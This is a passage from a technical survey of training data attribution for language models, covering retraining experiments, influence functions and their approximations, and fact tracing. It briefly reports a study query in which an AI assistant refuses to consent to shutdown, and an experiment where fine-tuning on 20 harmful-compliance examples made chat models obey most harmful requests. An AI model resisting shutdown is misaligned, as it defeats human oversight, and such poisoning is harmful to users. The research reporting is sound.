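If the barrier is near zero, the mixtures work about as well as the two models, and researchers say the models lie in the same basin. A high barrier means the mixtures work badly. The researchers here also measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. For scale, they compared the barrier and the distance with the values for two unaltered models with different seeds.

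| Measure | Altered model and its twin | Two twins with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Replacing one training example moved the weights almost half as far as changing the seed did, yet the altered model stayed close to its twin's basin. This is possible because many different sets of weights compute almost the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs.

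Speck and Shepard point out that this kind of rearrangement inflates the distance between models with different seeds, so 44.1% is a lower bound. The barrier between different seeds may also be close to its maximum, since the worst mixtures had a loss of about 8.1, against 3.2 for the models themselves. The exact ratio between the two percentages (about 15) is therefore not very meaningful, but the gap is large.

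The distance also barely depended on what the row contained, since random characters moved the weights as far as the prose did, to within 2%. For the Harrington passage, the distance was 1.4 at step 249, when the models clearly predicted the passage better, and 237 at the end, when the experiment could no longer detect any benefit. An engineer who measured influence by distance in weights would conclude that the passage mattered most when its effect on predictions had faded.

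### A true subject that was also in the corpus

The registered test compared the barriers for the Harrington and Nicol passages. The barriers differed by 0.0068 (p = 0.51), below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. The loss on unseen text differed by 0.0004, below its minimum detectable effect of 0.0013. The models did not detectably learn one passage better than the other, either at step 249 or at the end.

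Speck and Shepard registered this as a comparison between a true passage and a false one. After seeing the result, they reinterpreted it as a comparison between a subject that appears in the training text and one that doesn't. Nicol's full name appears four times in the training data, three of them in one article about him, and Harrington's never appears. But the Nicol passage is also the true one. If the models had learned it better, the reason could have been its truth, the earlier mentions of Nicol, or its wording. Speck and Shepard acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

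Separating truth from presence in the corpus would take four kinds of passage:

| | Subject in the corpus | Subject not in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | a well-documented event | a real event that nobody wrote about online |
| **False** | a popular misconception | an invention |

Each kind would need many passages, because any two passages also differ in vocabulary and rhythm. Speck and Shepard recommend using computing time for more passages before more seeds. Pairing by seed had removed almost no variance in the barrier, so a new pair of passages would improve precision about as much as a new seed and would also show whether the result applies to other texts.

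### When the measurement takes place

In other experiments too, a text's effect peaks soon after the model trains on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced whole batches at nine points in a training run. The loss on a replacement batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had seen it, then slowly rose as the model forgot it. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorization, used passages that appeared 256 times in the training data. The models predicted these passages best after the last copy, then gradually got worse. Models that saw inserted texts only early in training also did worse on them at the end than models that saw them late.

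Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied a larger model, OLMo 2 1B, using its real training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI has published this model, which has about a billion weights, along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training with extra documents inserted, and used the institute's own run with the same seed as the control. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert.

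The measured effect was how much better the new model predicted the inserted document than the control did, minus the same difference for its partner. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token at the end of the run. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most about 21% of their peak effect.

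The partner papers, which Banaei and colleagues never inserted, still gained 0.042 nats compared with the control, because the new run contained more scientific papers like them. An inserted paper gained only 0.023 nats more than its partner. Without the partners, the researchers would have attributed the whole gain on an inserted paper to training on that paper, when most of it came from training on similar ones.

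These results don't conflict with the null results for GPT-2. An effect of 0.022 nats is below both of the minimum detectable effects in Speck and Shepard's finished models, so they could easily have missed it with eight seeds. Banaei and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over thousands of documents, but the effect varied a lot between documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, they identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones by comparison with the control. By contrast, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection of documents.

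### Comparing many models trained on random subsets

An older approach uses the same set of models to score every document, rather than training a new pair for each. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, whose 400 models appeared in the previous section, argued that two models differing in one example give too noisy a signal to be useful. Their score, called counterfactual memorization, compares the average accuracy of the models trained on a document with that of the models not trained on it. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the data, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not.

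They checked whether 400 models were enough by splitting them into separate groups and comparing the document rankings from each group. Groups of 96 models already produced closely matching rankings.

This method is more efficient, but it doesn't keep the rest of the data fixed. The score is an average over many possible training sets, each a quarter of the full size, so it can differ from the effect of deleting the document from the full set. Models trained without the document may still have seen a near-copy of it. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39).

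Memorization also increased as the models made more passes over the same data. For about 59% of the news articles, the score rose at every stage the researchers checked. Still, 85% of the articles never scored above 0.2, even after 60 passes.

Zhang and colleagues used the same subtraction to measure how a training document affects predictions of a different text. For a typical text, no single training document had much effect. The highest scores were for near-identical copies, such as 0.378 for a Reuters story that appeared at two web addresses. Two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game scored 0.067. One training article said that Butterball had recalled "nearly 80,000 pounds" of turkey. Its influence on the model's predictions of another outlet's report of "more than 70,000 pounds" was 0.036, but that score doesn't show how much turkey the company recalled.

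### The effect as a shift in a distribution of models

Averages can hide an effect as well as reveal one. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes the distribution, and they describe several ways to measure the change. Let X be the measured behaviour of a model trained with the example, and Y that of a model trained without it:

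- **Mean influence** is E(X) − E(Y), which is the leave-one-out effect used so far.
- **Variance increase influence** is Var(Y) − Var(X). It is positive if removing the example makes the results less consistent from run to run.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance between the two distributions, measured by how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.

Suppose every model trained with the web page gives "30 days" a probability of 0.5. Of the models trained without it, half give "30 days" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the page's mean influence is zero, even though removing it greatly changes how often customers get that answer from any one model.

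Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this when they fitted small networks to points on a graph. The point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most was different from one whose removal shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. In two small prediction tasks, only 8% to 11% of the groups of training examples in the top tenth by mean influence were also in the top tenth by variance.

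They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". In one of their experiments, a small network predicted the strength of concrete. The distributions of results across random seeds overlapped almost completely for different missing examples, and their averages could be told apart only with hundreds of seeds.

### How many pairs an experiment needs

An experimenter can work out the required number of seeds in advance. For a paired comparison with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect) and a 5% significance level, the number of pairs is approximately

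n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the true effect and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For an effect of 0.005 nats and a standard deviation of 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 16, or about 125 pairs.

That standard deviation is realistic because it is close to the 0.022 for the Harrington passage at the end of training. Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took about 9.8 hours, so 125 pairs run one after another would take 2,450 hours, or about 102 days. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many pairs. With eight pairs and the same standard deviation, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.023 nats, more than four times the effect in question.

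### What a null result permits

An experimenter who finds nothing can report that she detected no effect on this measure at this point in training, and give the minimum detectable effect. Speck and Shepard's result for the Harrington passage makes a lasting gain of 0.039 nats unlikely, but it is easily compatible with a gain of 0.005. It also doesn't rule out a change in behaviour they didn't measure, such as how the model answers a question about the Beatles' pianists.

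A null result can also occur because other examples taught the model the same thing, as with the two copies of the refund line. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that retraining without an example removes only the knowledge that example added. A null result also does not show whether an example is true. Speck and Shepard's finished models gave null results for both prose passages, the true one and the invented one.

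## Influence functions: estimating the effect without retraining

An engineer can retrain a model to test one suspect web page, but to test a million she needs an estimate she can compute from the model she already has. An influence function calculates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted very slightly less in training, then scales that shift up linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely. For neural networks, this estimate can differ a lot from the leave-one-out effect, even when the arithmetic is accurate.

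### Deriving the formula

Training searches for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Suppose one example, z, counts for less by an amount ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise [average loss over all n examples − ε × (loss on z)]

At ε = 0 these are the trained model's weights. At ε = 1/n the two terms for z cancel, which has the same effect as removing z. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the influence function from this setup:

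1. At the lowest point, the gradient is zero. Otherwise a small move of the weights would lower the loss further.
2. When ε rises above zero, the gradient at the old weights is no longer zero, so the weights have to move until it is. They move a long way where the loss curves gently and a short way where it curves steeply. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a change in the gradient into the move of the weights that would produce it. The weights therefore move by about ε × H⁻¹g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z.
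3. The engineer cares about the loss on some query q, such as the answer "30 days". To find its change, multiply the move of each weight by the gradient of the query's loss for that weight, g(q), and add up the results. With ε = 1/n, this gives

estimated rise in the loss on q after removing z = (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive score means that the loss would rise without z, so z helped the model predict the query text. This matches the sign used so far for influence on the log-probability, which falls when the loss rises. Not every paper uses this convention. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, Koh and Liang, who brought the method to deep learning in 2017, increased the example's share of the loss instead of reducing it, which reverses the sign.

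### Five thermometer readings

Suppose five thermometers in the shop's stockroom show 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 degrees. A simple model has a single weight, θ, which is its estimate of the temperature. Its loss on a reading x is ½(θ − x)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the readings, 10.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −20 for the reading of 30, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing this reading changes θ by (1/5) × 1 × (−20) = −4. The other four readings have a mean of 5, so the true change is −5.

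| Reading removed | True change in the mean | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 30 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

Every estimate is 20% too small, because the formula still divides by five when only four readings remain. The ranking is still correct, and the error would be negligible with a million readings.

The formula's error can be larger when it predicts a loss. If the query is a new reading of 6, its loss is 8 when θ is 10 and 0.5 when θ is 5, so removing the reading of 30 lowers the loss by 7.5. The formula gives (1/5) × 4 × (−20) = −16, which would make the loss negative. It overshoots because it extends the slope at θ = 10 in a straight line, while the true loss flattens out as θ approaches 6.

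Neither −4 nor −5 shows whether 30 is a typing error for 3 or the only accurate reading. The heating may be on and the other four thermometers broken. The calculation uses the five readings and the model, not the room's actual temperature.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, that training has reached that point, and that removing an example is a small enough change for a linear approximation to describe its effect. Simple statistical models often meet these conditions. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

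Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no downward curvature, and add a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. Adding λ is called damping, and it has the side effect of penalising any move away from the trained weights.

Bae and colleagues found that after these repairs the formula approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining. They broke the discrepancy into five parts:

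- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes a move away from weights that are already trained.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they are.
- If training stopped early, retraining changes the weights partly through extra training that has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula draws a straight line where the true response curves.
- Software can only approximate the inverse Hessian.

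Only the last two are errors of calculation, and they were small. In every neural network tested, including a small language model, most of the discrepancy came from the first three.

What the formula does approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. This is the set of weights that minimises

(average mismatch with the trained model's outputs) − ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained weights)²

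The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second makes the model worse at predicting z, and the third keeps the weights near their old values. In the refund case, the PBRF describes how the assistant's answer would change if the engineer made this particular model worse at predicting the web page while otherwise disturbing it as little as possible. The resulting model differs from the one she would get by retraining without the page.

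To compare the two quantities, the researchers removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from a training set of handwritten digits. The table shows how well the changes in loss that the formula predicted correlated with three sets of measured changes, for three of their five networks.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
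| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first column probably makes the formula look worse than it is, because single retraining runs are noisy, as the previous section explained, and no method can predict noise. The last column is good evidence that the formula approximates the PBRF. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that these estimates still help with tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't need exact retraining.

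It is less clear whether the PBRF is close enough to what an engineer wants to know. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, test their estimates against the PBRF but leave this question open. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits in the network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, whose work on distributions of models appeared in the previous section, are more optimistic. They derive the formula as a limit of methods that follow the training run, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss.

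### Making the formula fit a language model

A small GPT-2 model has 124 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 15,000 trillion entries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that even the gradient of a single training example takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

The solution that takes the least compute is to leave out the Hessian. The score is then g(q)ᵀg(z), the similarity between the two gradients. If they point the same way, a training step on z also lowers the loss on q. Leaving out the Hessian treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, which is far from true of neural networks.

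Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) estimates the curvature of each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC therefore builds one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the output gradients vary together, then combines them as if the inputs and output gradients were independent. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two tables have about 10 million entries in total, compared with 5.6 trillion in the layer's full curvature table. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature more accurately along the directions K-FAC found.

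Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence for models with up to 52 billion weights, up from the previous record of 300 million. They shared each pass over the training gradients among dozens of queries, but could still search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts. They also covered only the multilayer perceptron layers and only the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning.

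One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 training texts shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both passages had high influence scores, though neither is a true account of anything. Influence was generally spread over many texts, so the estimated effect of any single text was usually small.

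Random projection makes the gradients smaller. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to compress it into a much shorter list. On average, similarities between the compressed gradients are close to the original similarities. The software can store the short lists once and reuse them for every later query. LoGRA, a more recent method, compresses each layer's gradient from two sides, so it needs much smaller random tables. *LoRIF*, whose 2,550 training runs appeared in the previous section, compresses the stored gradients again by writing each as a product of thin tables. Heo and colleagues instead select the most informative directions and keep only a plus or minus sign for each, along with a shared scale. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested, with a sixteenth of the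 storage.

Finally, many implementations scale all gradients to the same length before comparing them. This step, called unit normalisation, prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating every ranking. But the resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1, which no longer estimates how much the loss would change. In the thermometer example, which has only one weight, every reading would score 1 or −1, and the reading of 30 would look no more influential than the reading of 8.

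Unit normalisation also favours very short texts, because a single name can make up most of their gradient. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the Wikipedia sentences from which a model had learned certain facts, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation.

### Following the training run instead

All of these methods use only the finished model, so they cannot account for when the model trained on an example. Suppose the thermometer model starts at 0 and makes a single pass through the readings, moving halfway towards each one. It ends at 18.06 if the order is 2, 4, 6, 8, 30, and at 4.19 if the order is reversed. Removing 30 means skipping the step towards it.

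| Position of the 30 | True change from removing it | Formula at the finished model | Direct effect of its own step | Derivative through the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | −11.94 | −2.39 | −11.94 | −11.94 |
| first | −0.94 | −5.16 | −15.00 | −0.94 |

The formula gets the comparison backwards. It gives the reading more influence when it came first, even though the four steps that followed almost erased its effect.

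TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates influence from the direct effect of each training step. At several saved points in training, it multiplies the gradient of the example by the gradient of the query and by the learning rate, then sums the results. As the fourth column shows, this can overstate the influence of early examples, because it leaves out how later steps change their effect.

The last column comes from differentiating through the entire training run, which researchers call unrolling. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for real networks. It fixes the seed and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on how much each example counts. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in that amount would affect the query's loss. This doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss or a finished training run. SOURCE, from 2024, approximates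 the same calculation with less computation.

The derivative matches the true change exactly in the thermometer example because the model is so simple. In a neural network it is still a straight-line estimate, and it describes one run with one seed. The estimate may be poor early in training, when Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight could send a run to a different solution. The amount of computation is a more immediate problem. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries, though that may not matter to an engineer investigating one serious mistake.

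### Checking estimates against retraining

The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which came into use with TRAK. It measures how well the scores predict what happens when a model trains on only part of the data:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train models on each subset and record the loss on a query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. A higher total should mean a lower loss.
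4. Rank the subsets by their totals and by the models' actual performance on the query, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Then average over the queries.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Because the LDS uses only rankings, the thermometer estimates being 20% too small would not lower their score.

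*LoRIF* reports the LDS for a small GPT-2 model and 232,585 Wikipedia passages. It uses 100 subsets, with five models for each, and 487 queries. The table gives the results for the largest setting of each compressed method. TrackStar is a projection method that estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activity on the training example and the query, without using gradients.

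| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time to score all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

Leaving out curvature lowers the score from around 0.3 to 0.06. Heavy compression also lowers it. LoGRA's score fell from 0.312 to 0.137 with 36 GiB of storage instead of 575 GiB.

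Even the best score is far from 1, and seed noise probably explains little of the gap. If the seed mattered as little here as Vary and colleagues found for GPT-2, a perfect method would score about 0.96 with five models averaged per subset.

The LDS tests predictions about half the training data at a time, so *LoRIF* also tests single removals, using its 2,550 runs on 1,024 passages. The researchers picked the 50 passages to remove at random before calculating any scores, so the test did not favour examples that a method had ranked highly. They deleted each passage from its batch, leaving seven passages instead of eight, and did not change the other batches. For each query, they then averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds.

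For each query, they ranked the 50 passages by measured effect and by estimated effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). They did not run this test on EK-FAC or any other method.

If the effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.4 puts about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for a general claim, because they reflect the choice of queries but not the choice of the 50 passages. The researchers averaged the influence scores over 50 trained models, whereas an engineer usually has one. Still, this test compares the estimates with the actual leave-one-out effect, and the estimates did contain real information about it.

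For models too large to retrain, researchers often use a quicker check, the tail-patch score. They take the examples that a method ranks highest, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the query text rises. On OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the rise was 0.99% for examples chosen by LoRIF and 0.14% for those chosen by representation similarity. The score measures the effect of seeing an example again, so it is only indirect evidence about how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without that example.

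### Single examples and groups

The simplest estimate for a group of examples is the sum of their separate scores, but it gets less accurate as the group grows. Removing both 8 and 30 from the thermometer readings moves the mean by −6, while the two estimates add up to −3.6. The error is 40%, twice as large as for a single reading. Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks, where the straight-line error rose sharply with the share of the data removed.

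The sum also doesn't account for redundancy. If two web pages repeat each other, like the two copies of the refund line, accurate estimates for each can add up to almost zero, even if removing both pages would change the answer.

Group removals give the most convincing evidence that influence scores pick out examples that matter, because a group's effect is much easier to distinguish from noise than a single example's. With ten queries, *LoRIF* removed either the 128 highest-scoring or the 128 lowest-scoring of 232,585 passages and retrained the model. It then measured perplexity, which rises with the loss and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose by 0.87 without the highest-scoring passages and fell by 0.07 without the lowest-scoring ones. When it removed 1% of the passages, the changes were +2.87 and −0.68. Both versions trained on the same amount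 of text, so the difference must come from which passages were missing.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a larger test on grammar. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the training sentences that contained the pattern. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained.

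For every pattern and all five of their starting models, accuracy fell further than it did after they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

This result supports the ranking of the group as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one of the 60,000 sentences had a measurable effect. Dai and colleagues interpret a single score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more emphasis, rather than as a prediction of what retraining without the sentence would do.

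### Do influence functions work on large language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion weights each on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Afterwards the models complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, up from almost none. The researchers then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked how often the training example ranked highest by influence functions was one of the 20.

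When half the training examples were harmful, three influence methods each ranked a harmful one first in at least 92.5% of cases for Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, they did so in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases. Picking at random would have succeeded 8% of the time. For a harmful answer about insider trading, one method's top result was tips for recycling paper. Representation similarity found a harmful example in 97.7% of cases.

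The results varied a lot between tasks. For arithmetic problems of ten types, the influence methods matched a Llama 2 answer to a training problem of the same type 98% to 99% of the time. For sentences expressing one of five emotions, they succeeded 27% to 33% of the time, not far above the about 20% expected by chance.

Li and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence functions itself. They argue that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, described in the previous section, the models' weights did change a lot while their predictions hardly changed. But the full formula multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the query's loss, so a change that leaves that loss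 the same adds nothing to the score. It would be more accurate to object that the loss on one fixed text may not reflect a change in what the model would write.

The test is also flawed because it assumes the harmful examples are the most influential without removing any of them individually. As a group they caused the harmful behaviour, because models trained only on harmless examples stayed safe. But with 20 similar examples, removing one may change little, so a small score for each could be accurate. Redundancy doesn't explain why recycling tips ranked first, though, and that looks like a real failure.

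Li and colleagues' test also favours representation similarity, because it rewards finding training examples that resemble the query, which is what the method does. In the *LoRIF* experiments, the same general approach had an LDS of 0.010, so it was almost useless for predicting the results of retraining. The two experiments used different models and data, but together they suggest that a method's ability to find similar examples is separate from its ability to predict the effect of removal.

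Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC either, and a better approximation of the curvature might have improved their results. Sindlinger and colleagues compared plain K-FAC with simpler methods on models that they trained from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Unlike Li and colleagues, they made sure that the training sentences in question had made a difference to the queries they tested. They removed all the sentences they could find with a given grammatical pattern, trained a second model without them, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

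They then scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a query minus its influence on the incorrect version, and looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", only about 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Many of the top-ten sentences without the exact pattern were related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee", so counting them as mistakes may be too strict.

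Influence functions therefore seem to provide real but unreliable information about language models. A high score is a reason to test a record by removing it, but it doesn't replace that test.

### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of scoring training examples. Four are based on gradients, three on the model's internal activity, two on separate text-embedding models (which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning), and three on shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five tasks each and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents for each pairing of model and task.

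Methods from different families produced very different rankings. The correlation between the rankings from gradient methods and those from text embeddings was negligible, and this pattern held across models of different sizes and makers. An engineer who switches from one family to another will probably get a largely different list of suspect examples. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their comparison can't show which list is closer to the actual effect of removing examples.

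Rankings also differed within the gradient family. Plain gradient similarity and a version with a curvature correction had almost no rank correlation on average, yet the scores from one could often be used to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that the methods agree on individual comparisons even when their full rankings differ. But their test can succeed without such agreement, because it fits a separate model for each query, and that model can learn to reverse the order. The two methods may therefore agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others.

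The same approximation can give different rankings depending on how the software applies it. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC-style curvature to 500,000 sentences in three ways. Two compress the gradients and store them, and their rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with each other. The third shares each pass over the data among many queries, as Grosse and colleagues did, and simplifies the query gradients to save memory. Its rankings correlated at 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other two. The comparison used only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern, so the exact figures are uncertain.

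## Whether the most influential documents state the fact in question

The training documents that most influence a model's answer often don't state the fact in question. For example, the documents with the most influence on the answer "30 days" may not say that the refund window is 30 days. In most tests so far, plain keyword search has found the documents that state a fact more reliably than influence methods have. However, the documents that the better influence methods rank highest tend to change the model's answer more than those found by keyword search.

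The evidence suggests both that the influence estimates are poor and that models really do depend on documents that don't state the fact.

### The first test on facts

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the problem of fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual statement. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences from a dataset that lists the facts each sentence expresses. They kept only the questions about these facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and assumed that it had learned each fact from the sentences that state it.

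They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank:

mean reciprocal rank = average over questions of 1 / (rank of the first document that states the fact)

If the first such document ranks first for one question, second for another and tenth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. A perfect score is 1.

The keyword search was BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question, gives rare words more weight, and does not use the model. It scored 0.776. TracIn alone scored at most 0.624, and the best method that used the model, TracIn combined with representation similarity, scored 0.677. The methods that used the model also had an easier task, because they only had to rank a shortlist that included every sentence stating the fact.

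Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test put influence methods at a disadvantage. mT5's original training had included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of the facts already, leaving fine-tuning little to change and making the gradients small. They call this saturation. The questions also shared many words with the sentences, which helps a keyword search. So they invented facts about numbered entities, such as "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII", and varied how they wrote the names. On these facts TracIn scored 1.00 and keyword search 0.877.

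In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) objected instead that the benchmark's labels did not identify the examples that most affected the model. Their method also lost to keyword search on the Wikipedia facts, which they blamed on the benchmark. But when they retrained the model without the examples that TRAK had picked, the model's accuracy on those facts fell further than when they removed the examples labelled as stating them.

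### TrackStar on a full training corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) moved the comparison from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, scored every passage, and the compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. They used 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

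The researchers measured support and influence separately. For support, they used a second language model to label whether each passage stated the fact, then calculated the mean reciprocal rank from those labels. They checked 200 passages by hand and found that the model had wrongly accepted 13% and wrongly rejected 11%.

The researchers measured influence with the tail-patch score from the previous section, which is the rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a passage. They averaged this score over the ten passages each method ranked highest.

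This test adds a training step rather than removing any data. The model had already seen every passage twice, so a passage could have been essential the first time and still have almost no effect the third time.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
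| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its main curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same, also without unit normalisation | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

Keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found affected the model about two and a half times as much.

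The tail-patch score probably favours TrackStar. A passage's gradient largely determines how a training step on it changes the weights, so a method that looks for gradients similar to the query's comes close to selecting passages that score well on this test. Comparing gradients doesn't guarantee a good score, though. The version in the last row also does this and scored near zero, partly because it often picked long, irrelevant passages.

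A second experiment makes it less likely that keyword search picked poor examples of supporting text. Chang and colleagues ran the same extra training step on Wikipedia sentences that a dataset labels as stating each fact, and the answer's probability rose by 0.52%. It rose by 0.90% when they used the ten sentences that TrackStar ranked highest among 19.6 million from the same source.

The documents TrackStar ranked as most influential were more likely to state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Better models may also just yield better estimates of influence.

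### What the other influential documents contain

For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top-ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% named at least one of the entities, in whole or in part. Chang and colleagues give examples of several kinds:

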